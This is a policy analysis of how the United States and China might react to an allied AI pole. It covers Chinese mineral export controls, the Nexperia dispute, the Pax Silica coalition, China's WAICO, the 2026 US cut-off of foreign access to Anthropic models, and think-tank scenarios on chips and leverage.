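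On 3 July 2023 China announced that exporters of gallium and germanium would need licences from August. China produced nearly all of the world's newly refined gallium and about 60% of its germanium. Manufacturers use gallium in radar, phone and power chips, and germanium in optical fibre and infrared lenses. The announcement may have been a warning to the Netherlands and Japan, because the Dutch government had published its equipment rules three days earlier. It may also have been a warning to Washington, because Janet Yellen, the US treasury secretary, was due in Beijing that week. The Chinese commerce ministry said the licence requirement did not target any country.

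China's export rules on gallium and germanium affected American buyers most, according to trade figures. Exports of both metals almost stopped in August 2023. Allied buyers then began to receive licences, but Chinese customs recorded no shipments of either metal to the United States in the first ten months of 2024. On 3 December 2024, the day after Washington tightened its chip controls again, Beijing banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in principle. It also forbade anyone in a third country to pass Chinese supplies on to the United States, so a Japanese or German trader could break Chinese law by reselling them to an American customer.

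Beijing made at least one more direct threat to an ally. In September 2024, the press reported that Chinese officials had privately warned Japan of severe economic retaliation if it further restricted the sale and servicing of chipmaking equipment. Toyota feared that the retaliation would cut off its access to minerals for its cars. Because such threats are made in private, the public record probably understates how often Beijing made them.

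### The rare-earth rules of 2025

In April 2025, two days after President Donald Trump announced high tariffs on most countries, China required licences to export seven rare-earth elements and magnets made with them. Manufacturers need these metals for strong magnets, lasers and some steps in chipmaking, and China refines most of the world's supply. The rule covered exports to every country, including Japan and the EU's members, which had not imposed the tariffs that provoked it. Within weeks, parts makers in Europe had closed production lines and Suzuki had suspended production of a car model in Japan. In July, the EU had to negotiate its own arrangement for faster licences.

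Beijing went much further on 9 October, adding five elements to its export controls and claiming authority over some goods made abroad. A foreign company would need a Chinese licence to export certain products if listed Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of their value. American export controls had long worked in a similar way. Officials would also review, case by case, exports meant for making the most advanced chips or for AI research with potential military uses.

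That last provision would have mattered a great deal to an AI pole because it covered chips with features of 14 nanometres or smaller, which include every leading AI processor. It would also have let Chinese officials ask how the buyer intended to use them. TSMC, Samsung and their equipment suppliers would have faced these questions even if their governments had no dispute with China.

China issued the October rules in response to the United States extending its trade blacklist on 29 September to any company at least half owned by a listed one. That change brought thousands of Chinese subsidiaries under US controls. Trump and President Xi Jinping met in South Korea on 30 October, and each side then suspended its new rules for a year. In November 2026 China extended its suspension for two more months, as Fitzgerald (2026) reports in *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months*.

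China also suspended part of its December 2024 mineral ban. Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) gives the suspension's current end date as 27 January 2027. American military users still cannot buy the metals, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). Neither suspension removed the general licence requirements of 2023 and April 2025, which also apply to allies. The allies benefited from the truce over the October rules but had no part in negotiating it.

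### Nexperia

China's most direct action against an allied government's decision concerned Nexperia, a Netherlands-based chipmaker owned by the Chinese company Wingtech. Nexperia makes simple, cheap components that carmakers buy in bulk. It produced most of its silicon wafers in Germany and Britain. According to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026), about 70% of its shipments came from a plant in Dongguan, in southern China, that tested and packaged the chips.

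On 30 September 2025 the Dutch government used a 1952 law to give itself power over Nexperia's main decisions, because it feared that the company's owner, Wingtech, would move technology and production out of Europe. A week later an Amsterdam court suspended Nexperia's chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, who had founded Wingtech. Washington had already blacklisted Wingtech, and court documents showed that American officials had told the Dutch in June that Zhang would probably have to leave for Nexperia to avoid being blacklisted too. The Dutch government denied acting under American pressure.

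China banned exports from Nexperia's Dongguan plant on 4 October. Carmakers had only small stocks of the chips, and within a month Honda had cut production in North America. Nexperia's Dutch management then stopped sending Dongguan the wafers it needed.

China had put pressure on the Netherlands, but the ban first eased through a bargain with the United States, after Trump and Xi met. The White House announced that China would let Nexperia's trade resume, and China's Ministry of Commerce confirmed in *MOFCOM Spokesperson's Remarks on Nexperia-Related Issues* that it had exempted chips for civilian use. The Dutch government suspended its order on 19 November, but the court's measures against Wingtech remained.

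The dispute over Nexperia's ownership continued into 2026. In July the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, went to Beijing hoping to end the disagreements over Nexperia and ASML, according to NL Times' *Netherlands tried to settle Nexperia, ASML disputes on trade visit to China* (2026). Xinhua's *China, Netherlands agree to help firms resolve Nexperia dispute* (2026) reports that the two governments agreed that month to help the companies settle the ownership dispute by consultation. By September a Chinese court had frozen more than €270 million of Nexperia's assets, according to IO+'s *Chinese court freezes €270 million in Nexperia holdings* (2026). In November the officials appointed by the Dutch court to oversee Nexperia were looking for investors. Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports Wingtech's claim that they had proposed separating the Chinese operations,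 though the officials denied planning to divide the company.

| Chinese measure | Likely trigger | Who was covered | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallium and germanium licences, August 2023 | American, Dutch and Japanese chip controls | All foreign buyers | The suspensions of 2025 and 2026 left it in place |
| Gallium, germanium and antimony ban, December 2024 | American chip controls | American buyers, and anyone reselling to them | Suspended until 27 January 2027, except for military users |
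| Rare-earth licences, April 2025 | American tariffs | All foreign buyers | The suspensions of 2025 and 2026 left it in place |
| Wider rare-earth rules, October 2025 | American blacklist rule | All foreign buyers, and some goods made abroad | Suspended in November 2025 and again in November 2026 |
| Nexperia export ban, October 2025 | Dutch intervention in the company | One Dutch-based company | Civilian exemptions from November 2025 |

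Beijing also took measures against Washington that did not directly affect allies. In September 2025 it opened an investigation into whether American chip restrictions discriminated against China (China's Ministry of Commerce, *MOFCOM Spokesperson's Remarks on China's Initiation of an Anti-Discrimination Investigation*). An allied AI pole could therefore expect Beijing to aim most of its retaliation at Washington, but its members could not count on escaping the effects. If a member took control of a Chinese-owned company or cut off Chinese customers, Beijing might retaliate against it directly.

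### Did the controls make China spend more on chips?

Chinese officials often say that foreign restrictions only strengthen their country's determination to make its own chips, and many Western critics of export controls agree. Spending did rise. Companies in China bought about $50 billion of chipmaking equipment in 2024, up from $28 billion in 2022. In May 2024 the government set up the third and largest phase of its national chip investment fund, with 344 billion yuan ($47.5 billion).

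China's policy of self-reliance in chips is older than the allied controls. In 2014 China began its national chip fund with about 139 billion yuan, and in 2015 it published Made in China 2025, an industrial plan that included chips. *4 Chips Acts = 2 Successes + 2 Failures* (Hutcheson, 2026) treats the later chip policies of the United States, the EU and Japan as responses to that plan, which would make the allied measures partly an effect of Chinese spending.

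The size of the fund does not show whether the controls led Beijing to spend more. The second phase, in 2019, was 47% larger than the first. If the third had grown at the same rate, it would have been about 300 billion yuan, so the controls might account for the remaining 44 billion yuan or so ($6 billion). This estimate is rough because Washington had restricted sales to the Chinese companies ZTE in 2018 and Huawei in 2019, which may already have enlarged the second phase, and because local governments and private companies also invest heavily outside the fund.

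The controls had a clearer effect on what Chinese companies bought. Much of the jump in equipment spending went to foreign machines that companies wanted to get before a licence rule could block the purchase. Chinese chipmakers had tended to prefer foreign equipment because it worked better, but they ordered more from domestic suppliers once they could no longer count on getting it. In addition to the funding that subsidies can provide, those suppliers now had customers who had to help improve their machines. Sales at Naura, the largest Chinese equipment maker, doubled between 2022 and 2024.

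The cause is easier to see in the small example of Nexperia's Chinese arm. It began looking for other sources of wafers in the last quarter of 2025, after the Dutch side stopped deliveries. Its top executive said in August 2026 that it had gone from the cutoff to mass production on larger, 12-inch wafers in less than 11 months, as Zhang (2026) reports in *Nexperia China bounces back with global launch after Dutch wafer ban*. The claim comes from the company through state media. These are also simple chips that several Chinese factories could already make, and replacing ASML's best machines is far harder.

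After the United States allowed Nvidia to resume sales of its H20 processor to China in 2025, Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying it. Beijing may have wanted domestic AI chips regardless of American policy, or it may have concluded that any permission to buy foreign ones was temporary. In either case, American export controls accelerated a Chinese chip programme that would have existed without them, and easing them did not slow it down.

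The acceleration was a response to the refusal of Washington, The Hague and Tokyo to sell China things it wanted. An allied pole would give Beijing much less reason to react this way if it built its own models and kept selling to China. If the pole adopted joint export controls, either as a condition of American help or to protect its own technology, Beijing would have the same reason to react as in 2023.

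## Pax Silica, China's AI organisation and pressure to choose, 2025 to 2026

In December 2025 the United States launched Pax Silica, a coalition on AI supply chains that is far larger than Chip 4 and includes most of the countries that might form an allied AI pole. The US government later cut off foreign access to two of the best American AI models for almost three weeks. Seven months after Pax Silica's launch, China founded the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), and American officials then drafted a warning that partners could not belong to both groups.

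### What Pax Silica asks and offers

Seven countries signed the *Pax Silica Declaration* in Washington on 12 December 2025: the United States, Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea. They agreed to work together across the whole AI supply chain, from energy and minerals to chips, data centres and frontier models. They also said they would strengthen investment security, act against dumping and overcapacity, and cooperate in enforcing their own rules on sensitive technology. The declaration is not legally binding and mentions neither China nor export controls, but Bertuzzi (2026), in *The EU is set to join US-led chip alliance 'Pax Silica'*, describes the initiative as a way to coordinate export controls and slow China's technological rise.

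In return, the signatories "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners to the full stack" of AI technology. This does not guarantee access, and the declaration sets no minimum supply of chips, no notice period before a government withdraws a model and no procedure for complaints. Members can also take part in joint investment projects, and in early 2026 the United States announced plans to put $250 million into a consortium for energy and minerals.

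Individual projects may come with harder terms. The Philippines signed on to Pax Silica in April 2026 and planned a 4,000-acre industrial zone for chips and AI at New Clark City, north of Manila. In May the head of the Philippine agency in charge of the site said his government had refused US requests for American law to apply there and for American staff to have diplomatic immunity. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state who designed Pax Silica, denied seeking immunity and said the aim was legal certainty for investors.

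By the end of July 2026 the signatories also included India, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates, Norway, Germany, Italy and the EU itself. Canada and Taiwan take part as observers. Of the larger countries that might join an allied AI pole, only Canada and France have not signed in their own names, though the EU's signature covers France.

Helberg wanted Pax Silica's members to have useful industries, but he also said they had to be "fundamentally aligned with the United States on broader geopolitical issues", according to Science|Business' *Pax Silica is an attempt to circumvent China*. He said he wanted Europe to have a seat at the table. His condition was awkward for European governments, which were then resisting American threats to take over Greenland.

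### French objections and the EU's signature

On 27 March 2026, EU governments failed to authorise the European Commission to negotiate entry into Pax Silica. France would have voted against, according to Agence Europe's *Semiconductors*. French officials disputed that they were alone, saying in Agence Europe's *Pax Silica and semi-conductors* (2026) that seven other governments had also asked for clarification and questioned Washington's unwillingness to negotiate.

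France called Pax Silica an attempt to colonise Europe and thought it conflicted with the EU's plan to depend less on foreign suppliers. France and several other governments also wanted to know who would run the initiative, how it related to the G7, and whether the EU would lose any of its freedom to decide on export controls and foreign investment. Germany, Italy and the Netherlands firmly supported joining because they wanted the EU to be united in dealing with the United States.

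Several EU members, including Sweden and Finland, had meanwhile signed on their own. Bertuzzi reports that these separate decisions increased the pressure on Brussels to join as a bloc. Each new signature made it harder for the rest to hold out, so Washington could benefit without planning to divide the EU.

The Commission answered the objections by confirming, after consulting the State Department, that the declaration was a political statement and would not interfere with the EU's decisions. It also gave governments guarantees about their own role, according to Agence Europe's *EU Member States set to authorise Commission*. Ambassadors were due to approve entry on 3 June, the day the Commission proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act. The EU signed on 23 June. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) presents membership as a contribution to the EU's technology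 sovereignty.

France had delayed the EU's entry by almost three months and obtained useful clarifications. But the declaration bound neither the EU nor the United States, so the promise of access to American technology was no firmer than before.

### The cut-off of June 2026

On 12 June 2026, eleven days before the EU signed, the US Commerce Department used export controls to cut off foreign access to Anthropic's two most advanced models, and Anthropic had to withdraw them. Users normally reach such models over the internet, and the models run in data centres that the supplier controls or rents, so a withdrawal takes effect immediately. Chips that customers have already installed keep working after an export ban, but a company that had built a service on either of these models had to switch to another model or stop offering the service.

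Access returned on 1 July, after 19 days. OpenAI also limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. President Donald Trump had issued an executive order that month calling for a voluntary framework under which the government would see top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, describes the result as a licensing system in practice.

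Australia, Britain, Japan and South Korea had signed the Pax Silica Declaration six months earlier but still lost access to the models. Even so, the EU signed during the cut-off. Ten countries joined that week, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). In *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*, Combs (2026) reports that 35 countries endorsed a separate American declaration, the AI Opportunity Statement, which favours growth over strict regulation of AI.

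The EU had settled most of its internal argument before 12 June, which may explain why it did not stop. Other governments may have hoped that closer ties would protect them the next time. The cut-off strengthened the case for an allied pole, since it showed that an ally could lose a frontier model overnight regardless of what it had done. But it is poor evidence of how Washington would treat such a pole, because American officials were restricting an American product rather than opposing an allied one.

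### Helberg's case against digital sovereignty

Foreign users were still without the two models when the State Department published Helberg's essay *The Digital Sovereignty Trap* (2026) on 23 June. He was responding mainly to proposals at the United Nations that would give every country an "irreducible minimum" of AI, including its own computers, data and models. Helberg argued that if forty governments each paid for a national cloud, model and champion company, the likely result would be "synchronized mediocrity". He expected the companies' home markets to be too small to support them, and thought they would all be copying technology that American firms had already improved on.

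Helberg recommended that each country specialise in something others cannot do and get the rest from trusted partners. His example was 5G. The United States had no large manufacturer of 5G radio equipment and did not pay to create one. American companies bought the equipment from allies and concentrated on cloud services, software and AI, which Helberg considers the more valuable part. Pax Silica would apply the same idea, with one member supplying computing power and others supplying minerals, skilled people or capital. Each country would keep what its companies and institutions learned from using AI, and Helberg expects that knowledge to outlast any particular model.

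His argument against forty separate efforts is sound, but it does not apply to a joint laboratory, whose members would share the cost of training.

Helberg also objects that companies that copy an existing product earn little from it, and this objection does apply to a joint laboratory. Airbus is a counterexample, because it succeeded in an established market with an ordinary airliner. That approach may work less well in AI, because an airliner can sell for decades, whereas Helberg expects a leading model to be obsolete within a year. A laboratory that fell behind might never have a product that customers wanted.

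The essay's main weakness is that it does not discuss the withdrawal of access, which had happened eleven days earlier. American telephone companies could rely on 5G equipment from Sweden and Finland because it kept working once installed, and because neither government was likely to threaten the United States with a cut-off. Japan and Germany have less protection when they use a model that runs in an American data centre.

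Specialisation could itself give allies some protection. The Netherlands, for example, could restrict exports of ASML's chipmaking machines, and Japan could restrict exports of chemicals and silicon wafers. These measures would hurt the United States more slowly than losing a model would hurt an ally, because chip factories keep stocks and can go on using the machines they have. Dutch and Japanese companies would also lose sales. An ally that specialises would probably be richer in normal years but more exposed in a dispute. Whether that is a good bargain depends on how often and for how long Washington would cut off access, and one 19-day interruption is too little evidence to tell.

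### The draft letter on "duplicative initiatives"

On 14 August 2026 Reuters, in a report carried by The Jerusalem Post, revealed a draft letter from the State Department to the 35 countries that had signed the AI Opportunity Statement. American officials wrote that membership of Pax Silica was a commitment that could not "be held alongside membership in duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". They urged countries to "choose deliberately".

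The draft letter did not name China, but an American official told Reuters that its purpose was to make countries understand that "you can't have it both ways". The official found it hard to see how a trusted American partner could also join an initiative that China designed to promote a competing vision of AI. China had launched WAICO a month earlier.

The draft letter was undated, and Reuters could not establish when officials would send it or whether they would change it first. The State Department declined to comment. *Kazakhstan’s Role in Pax Silica After WAICO* (The Times of Central Asia, 2026) reports that the department had not publicly adopted the position as of 22 August. It is still not publicly known whether any government received the letter. The draft is therefore evidence of what some officials wanted, not of a settled policy.

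The letter's wording could apply to more than WAICO. An allied AI pole would duplicate American work almost by definition, but the letter objects only to duplication that also brings conflicting expectations. A joint laboratory that bought American chips and followed American security rules might therefore be acceptable. Officials could easily argue that a pole conflicted with Pax Silica if it reserved government contracts for its own models or refused to copy American export controls.

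Exclusion would also hurt some countries more than others. Pax Silica members can join investment projects, while countries that signed only the AI Opportunity Statement have expressed a "shared vision" with the United States and would lose little besides goodwill. The Next Web's *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose* quotes the analyst Rui Ma, who warned that alliances are not permanent and that the letter might do Washington more harm than good. Several software developers responded that countries should build their own systems and depend on neither superpower, though The Next Web considered this easier to propose than to fund.

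### What China offers through WAICO

Premier Li Qiang proposed WAICO in July 2025. Foreign Minister Wang Yi and representatives of 28 other countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records eight more signatures two weeks later. The 37 members include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Pakistan, Vietnam, South Africa and Kenya. Most are developing countries. No member of the G7 or the EU has joined (Milev, 2026, *The real purpose of Waico, China’s AI club*).

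Unlike Pax Silica, WAICO is a formal intergovernmental organisation, with a council that takes decisions and a secretariat that carries them out. According to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), it has three priorities:

- training people and sharing technology so that developing countries can use AI;
- matching countries that need AI with suppliers, and building open-source software together;
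- supporting the United Nations' work on AI governance.

SESEC, which follows Chinese standards policy for European standards bodies, also says WAICO members might end up adopting Chinese technical standards by default. This could affect an allied pole even though none of its likely members belongs to WAICO. Its countries would want to sell their models in Indonesia, Brazil and Kenya, which would be harder if governments there had already built their systems around Chinese ones.

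President Xi Jinping opened an AI conference in Shanghai the day after the signing. In his speech (Xi 2026, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*), he promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI courses and seminars over five years, and said China would give 30 countries access to its AI-based weather warning system. He encouraged open source and opposed "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, which Milev reads as a criticism of American policy.

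China's most attractive offer is its open-weight models. A government can download one and run it on its own computers, where neither Beijing nor the developer can switch it off. After the June cut-off, that was a clear advantage over a model that runs in an American data centre. Chinese models account for 41% of open-model downloads, according to a figure The Next Web attributes to the chief executive of Hugging Face, the main website for sharing such models.

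But Beijing may limit this offer. Reuters reported in July that Beijing was considering restrictions on foreign access to some of China's leading models, and in August it was still weighing them. Users could keep any model they had already downloaded but might not get the next one. A country that relied on Chinese models would then fall behind gradually instead of losing a service overnight. Such restrictions would remove some of an allied pole's cheapest competition and give other countries a reason to buy from the pole.

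### Beijing's statements on Pax Silica

China's clearest criticism of Pax Silica concerned Taiwan. On 24 December 2025 Peng Qing'en, a spokesman for China's Taiwan Affairs Office, responded to Taiwan's attendance at the first summit by objecting that the United States had given supporters of Taiwanese independence a stage (Taiwan Security Monitor, *The DPP authorities’ bottomless flattery of foreign powers and betrayal of Taiwan*). He also accused Taiwan's governing party of undermining the island's industries (CGTN, *China criticizes U.S. summit for platform given to Taiwan separatists*, 2025).

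China's foreign ministry spoke in more general terms. On the day of the WAICO signing, its spokesman Lin Jian said that China opposed both dividing countries by ideology and imposing a "technological blockade". The ministry's transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 16, 2026* (2026), does not mention Pax Silica. The Chinese embassy in Washington responded to the leaked letter by saying it opposed politicising trade and technology.

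None of these officials threatened Japan, South Korea or the EU for joining. Beijing had been similarly restrained over Chip 4. In both cases it had little reason to punish countries for signing a text that required nothing specific of them. Joint export controls would test that restraint more seriously.

### Kazakhstan in both groups

Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica on 25 June 2026 and became a founding member of WAICO three weeks later. Deputy Prime Minister Zhaslan Madiyev signed both texts, according to The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan Navigates Rival U.S. and China AI Frameworks* (2026) and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that at the Shanghai conference, President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev praised China's leadership and said WAICO could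 become a leading international institution. When Reuters revealed the draft letter, Kazakhstan was the only country known to have joined both groups.

Kazakhstan has a long-standing policy of working with competing powers. It borders China, one of its largest trading partners, and has resources that the United States wants. Kazakhstan produced about 40% of the world's mined uranium in 2025, and its uranium made up 28% of deliveries to American civilian reactors. A mining company there also plans to produce 15 tonnes a year of gallium, a metal whose export China has restricted.

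Kazakhstan did not reduce its work with China after the leak. On 18 August the two countries' academies of sciences agreed to develop an AI system for scientific research, according to Eurasianet's *US effort to pressure Central Asian states on AI development falling flat* (2026). They were also working on AI models for managing water. Zamir Karazhanov, a Kazakh political scientist, told The Times of Central Asia that American pressure would probably fail. Neighbouring Uzbekistan belongs only to WAICO, but a presidential aide said on 24 August that it wanted advanced American chips and models as well as cheaper Chinese ones.

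The two memberships may be easier to combine than the draft letter suggests. Kazakhstan's published summary of the WAICO agreement mentions no duty to share data, computing power or controlled technology. In January, before WAICO existed, Helberg said of countries with close ties to China that "different issues raise different levels of sensitivity", and distinguished minerals from chip manufacturing. By that standard, Washington could buy Kazakh uranium without much concern and be stricter about data centres.

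Kazakhstan appears to have still belonged to both groups in late 2026, without any announced penalty. That is evidence against strict exclusivity in practice, but it does not show how Kazakhstan would respond to an ultimatum, because Washington may never have delivered the ultimatum. Japan and South Korea would find a similar demand much harder to refuse, because they rely on American troops for their defence and Kazakhstan does not.

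Singapore is a second case to watch because it signed the Pax Silica Declaration at the start. On 9 September, weeks after the leak, its digital ministry, MDDI (2026), told parliament that China had invited Singapore to join WAICO and that Singapore was considering it. The minister said Singapore judged each initiative by its purpose and its fit with national interests, and saw little value in comparing such groups one to one.

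### Cohere, Aleph Alpha and Noetra

While these coalitions were forming, companies in allied countries were building AI capacity. A deal brought together Cohere, a Canadian developer that sells language models to businesses and governments, and Aleph Alpha, a German company with similar customers. The deal is closer to an allied pole than a national project would be, because it crosses a border and pools scarce engineers. But private owners control the companies, and neither government has committed to building a frontier model through them. Japan's Noetra, which is developing models for robots and factories, is a national project.

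Neither the US nor the Chinese government appears to have objected publicly to the Cohere–Aleph Alpha deal or to Noetra, offered to join or fund them, or announced a programme in response. The US government had little reason to object, since Noetra plans to use Nvidia chips and neither venture threatens the lead of American laboratories.

China leads in industrial robots, so Beijing could have had a commercial reason to react to Noetra, but Noetra's factory models are still in development and have taken no sales from Chinese companies. Similarly, Boeing reacted strongly to Airbus only when it was about to lose a major customer. The two governments' silence so far could mean approval, indifference or a decision to wait, and it would be unsafe to assume that either would ignore a successful frontier model.

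### American and Chinese talks without the allies

DW reported in July 2026 that the United States and China were planning their first government-level discussions on AI under Trump. On 26 September, six weeks after the draft letter leaked, they announced a formal AI dialogue that included a channel for reporting AI incidents. Washington was thus opening talks with Beijing while some of its officials wanted partners to stay out of China's organisation. These positions are compatible, because a government can negotiate with a rival without joining its institutions, but holding both could make the American demand harder to defend to Kazakhstan or Singapore.

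Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details. According to China's account, AI should remain "always under human control", a phrase Xi had used in Shanghai in July. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks contained that agreement.

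Japan, South Korea, Britain and the EU took no part in this dialogue or in the rare-earth truce of 2025. Their companies use American models and chips, so they could still have to follow any rules the dialogue produced.

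## Whether an AI pole would bring acceleration, participation or bargaining

The earlier projects suggest a forecast for an allied AI pole that rests on three premises:

- Washington obstructs an allied project while it thinks it can stop it, and bargains once it thinks it cannot.
- Beijing courts projects that look independent of Washington and opposes those that Washington leads.
- A new competitor makes the established ones speed up.

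If all three premises held for AI, the United States would first obstruct the pole and later make it an offer. China would encourage the pole, and developers in both countries would work faster because of it. But each premise fits only some of the cases, and AI differs from computers, airliners and satellites in ways that change the forecast.

### American obstruction and the supply of chips

The first premise fits the French computer embargo, which ended when the French weapons programme was too advanced for the embargo to matter. It also fits Galileo, which Washington called unnecessary before accepting it on conditions. It does not fit Airbus, which bought American engines from the start, or Japan's Fifth Generation project, which Washington answered with its own programmes. A narrower premise fits better, namely that Washington obstructs when a project threatens a military advantage or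 a large American market and also needs something that Washington controls.

Europe could finish Galileo without American parts, but an AI pole would need American-designed chips. Nvidia alone supplied GPUs, the main chips for training AI, to 52% of the national AI infrastructure projects tracked by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute (cited in Joshi 2026, *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI*). The alternatives are often American too. In February 2026, the United Arab Emirates agreed to pay for a large supercomputer in India that will follow Indian rules on data but use chips from Cerebras, another American company.

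A pole would also have to keep buying processors, because an AI developer needs new ones every few years to keep up, while a navigation satellite works for more than ten years. Washington could let a pole train its first model and still block the processors it needed for the second. In the earlier cases, American officials bargained when refusing no longer achieved much. Refusing to sell chips could remain effective for much longer, so officials could wait or demand more.

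Supporters of a pole reply that the United States also depends on its allies. Brookings lists the lithography machines, optics, measuring equipment, wafers and memory that Europe, Japan and South Korea supply to American technology companies. Restricting high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory attached to an AI processor, would probably be the quickest way to apply pressure, because every new AI processor needs more of it. South Korean companies make most of this memory, although the American company Micron makes some.

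This leverage is hard to use. The Dutch, Japanese and South Korean governments each control only part of it, and their companies would lose some of their best customers. Washington could also retaliate, because its export rules cover some equipment that foreign companies make with American technology. Brookings advises against using these supplies as a threat and treats mutual dependence as a reason for all sides to show restraint. That restraint would make a complete ban on chips unlikely. It would do less to prevent slow licences, limits on quantity or demands to inspect a data centre, because no ally would cut off supplies to the American chip industry over a delayed shipment.

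A pole could gain time by stockpiling processors. About two and a half years passed between the Pentagon's letter against Galileo and a signed agreement, so a stockpile that lasted that long could outlast a similar dispute. Brookings also suggests supporting chipmakers such as Samsung and Japan's Rapidus, designing chips to run industrial models, and keeping open-weight models in reserve. It concedes that none of this would close the gap in computing power at the frontier.

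### The measures Brookings expects

Brookings expects Washington to react even to a carefully presented project, and names four measures it might threaten or use:

- attaching conditions to licences for advanced GPUs;
- tightening the rules on what customers may do with rented cloud computing;
- using security relationships to discourage governments from taking part;
- invoking Section 232, a law that lets the president restrict imports on national security grounds, against chips and chipmaking equipment.

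Officials could apply and reverse the first two quickly, which makes them the most likely, though they also hurt Americans. In June 2026 Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it had to suspend the two restricted models for everyone, including Americans. Section 232 would work poorly against chipmaking equipment because American factories need the machines, but Washington could use it against finished chips from Japan or South Korea.

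Pressure through security relationships is the hardest of the four to judge. The disputes over computers, airliners and satellites included no open threat to withdraw American military protection. But Japan and South Korea might give in without an open threat, and outsiders would then see only an apparent loss of interest in the pole.

Brookings' own plan could provoke the reaction it predicts. Under the plan, member governments would promise suppliers from the coalition a fixed share of their purchases in areas such as defence, telecommunications and robotics. EU public bodies spend about €2 trillion a year, 200 times the public money planned for the AI gigafactories, so even a small share would give a pole a large income. Banks could also lend against the contracts. But American officials have objected most consistently to rules that exclude American sellers. Brookings recommends relying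 on the security exceptions in procurement law and choosing suppliers for security and performance instead of nationality alone. That might satisfy trade lawyers, but it would not stop Washington from opening a Section 301 case.

Money may matter as much as American policy. Brookings estimates that a credible effort in industrial AI would take several hundred billion dollars over several years, while the most plausible European and national funds could provide tens of billions. If American officials expected the project to run out of money, they would have little reason to obstruct it, and an early lack of opposition would be weak evidence that they accepted the pole.

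### Carnegie's four scenarios

In *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, a 2026 article for the Carnegie Endowment, Alasdair Phillips-Robins, Teddy Tawil and Sam Winter-Levy think two variables should guide middle powers. These are the speed of progress at the frontier and the "frontier premium", meaning how much better the leading models are than free or inexpensive ones. They combine the two into four scenarios: Chokepoint World, Tiered Access, Transform or Die, and Adopt for Advantage.

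In Chokepoint World, progress is fast and the premium is large. One company or a few have systems that others cannot easily copy, partly because they have learned to prevent distillation, in which a developer trains a weaker model on the answers of a stronger one. The United States keeps its lead in chips. Winter-Levy and his co-authors expect Washington to restrict the best models more aggressively as those models become more useful for cyberattacks and war. They think allied government agencies might get special access, but the public would not. They advise controlling part of the supply chain that the United States needs, which they consider useful in almost every scenario and most useful in this one.

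The same two variables affect how Washington would treat an allied pole, and it would probably resist less when the pole's members have less need for one. If the premium is large, the members would badly need their own model, but American officials would also have the strongest reasons to deny them chips. If the premium is small, the pole could start from a free open-weight model and Washington would have little to withhold, but the pole would also have little to sell.

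*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* goes further than Carnegie and treats access to AI as the one factor that overwhelmingly decides geopolitical outcomes. It argues that once AI does most of the work of improving AI, the leader's advantage can only grow. Airliners were different, because having a good one did not help Boeing design the next one much faster. The claim that a lead can only grow is too strong, because rivals can distil models, hire researchers or steal secrets. But if American and Chinese officials believed it, they would treat any pole near the frontier as a security problem, whatever its members' plans for it.

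### Civil and military uses in one model

Past bargains often worked because engineers could separate the part that worried Washington from the rest. General Electric made the sensitive core of a joint engine in the United States, and Europe moved Galileo's encrypted signal away from the American military one. A frontier model is harder to divide. The abilities that help it find and repair flaws in a hospital's software also help it find flaws to attack, and both uses depend on the same trained parameters.

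A pole could still offer safeguards, such as keeping its strongest model in guarded data centres, limiting some functions to approved users, or letting American specialists test a model before release. The United States would have to keep trusting these promises, whereas anyone with a suitable receiver can check a satellite's frequency. A thief could also copy a model's parameters in full, so American officials would care about how well the pole guarded its computers as well as whom it chose to serve.

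### How Beijing would classify the pole

China joined Galileo, bought Airbus aircraft and praised European autonomy, but criticised Chip 4 and Pax Silica. This record fits the second premise well, except that Beijing retaliated when Europe used its autonomy against Chinese interests.

An allied AI pole could look both independent and American-led. Its members would mostly be American allies that had signed Pax Silica, and they would probably train on Nvidia chips. But they would also be reducing their dependence on American models, a step Beijing has encouraged for years. Chinese officials would learn more from the pole's rules than from its membership. They would probably treat it as part of the American camp if it adopted American export controls or barred Chinese equipment, but they would have reason to encourage it if it sold to Chinese customers and made its own export decisions.

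China's position has also changed since it joined Galileo, when it had a small regional navigation system and much to learn from Europe. It already has AI models near the frontier and gives many of them away, so it would learn little about language models from a pole that was behind. It might instead want access to chip technology and to data from European and Japanese factories. Brookings considers such data hard to replicate and proposes training shared models without moving the raw data out of the plants. This would protect the data from Chinese partners as well as from competing members.

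Beijing could affect the pole without joining or threatening it. Brookings notes that cheap Chinese open-weight models already weaken the commercial case for paying to build another general-purpose model. Chinese developers release these models for their own reasons, so a new release would not by itself be evidence of obstruction, though it could reduce the pole's income as much as deliberate obstruction would.

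### Whether another developer makes the others hurry

American and Chinese developers already race each other, and the pole would be small. The €30 billion ($35 billion) planned for the EU's gigafactories covers several years, while five American companies may spend more than $700 billion in 2026 alone. If Europe spread its money evenly over four years, it would spend little more than 1% of that 2026 total each year.

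Several mathematical models describe what happens when another developer joins a race. Their assumptions show when a newcomer affects the race, although their results conflict and they were not designed to forecast the effect of an allied pole.
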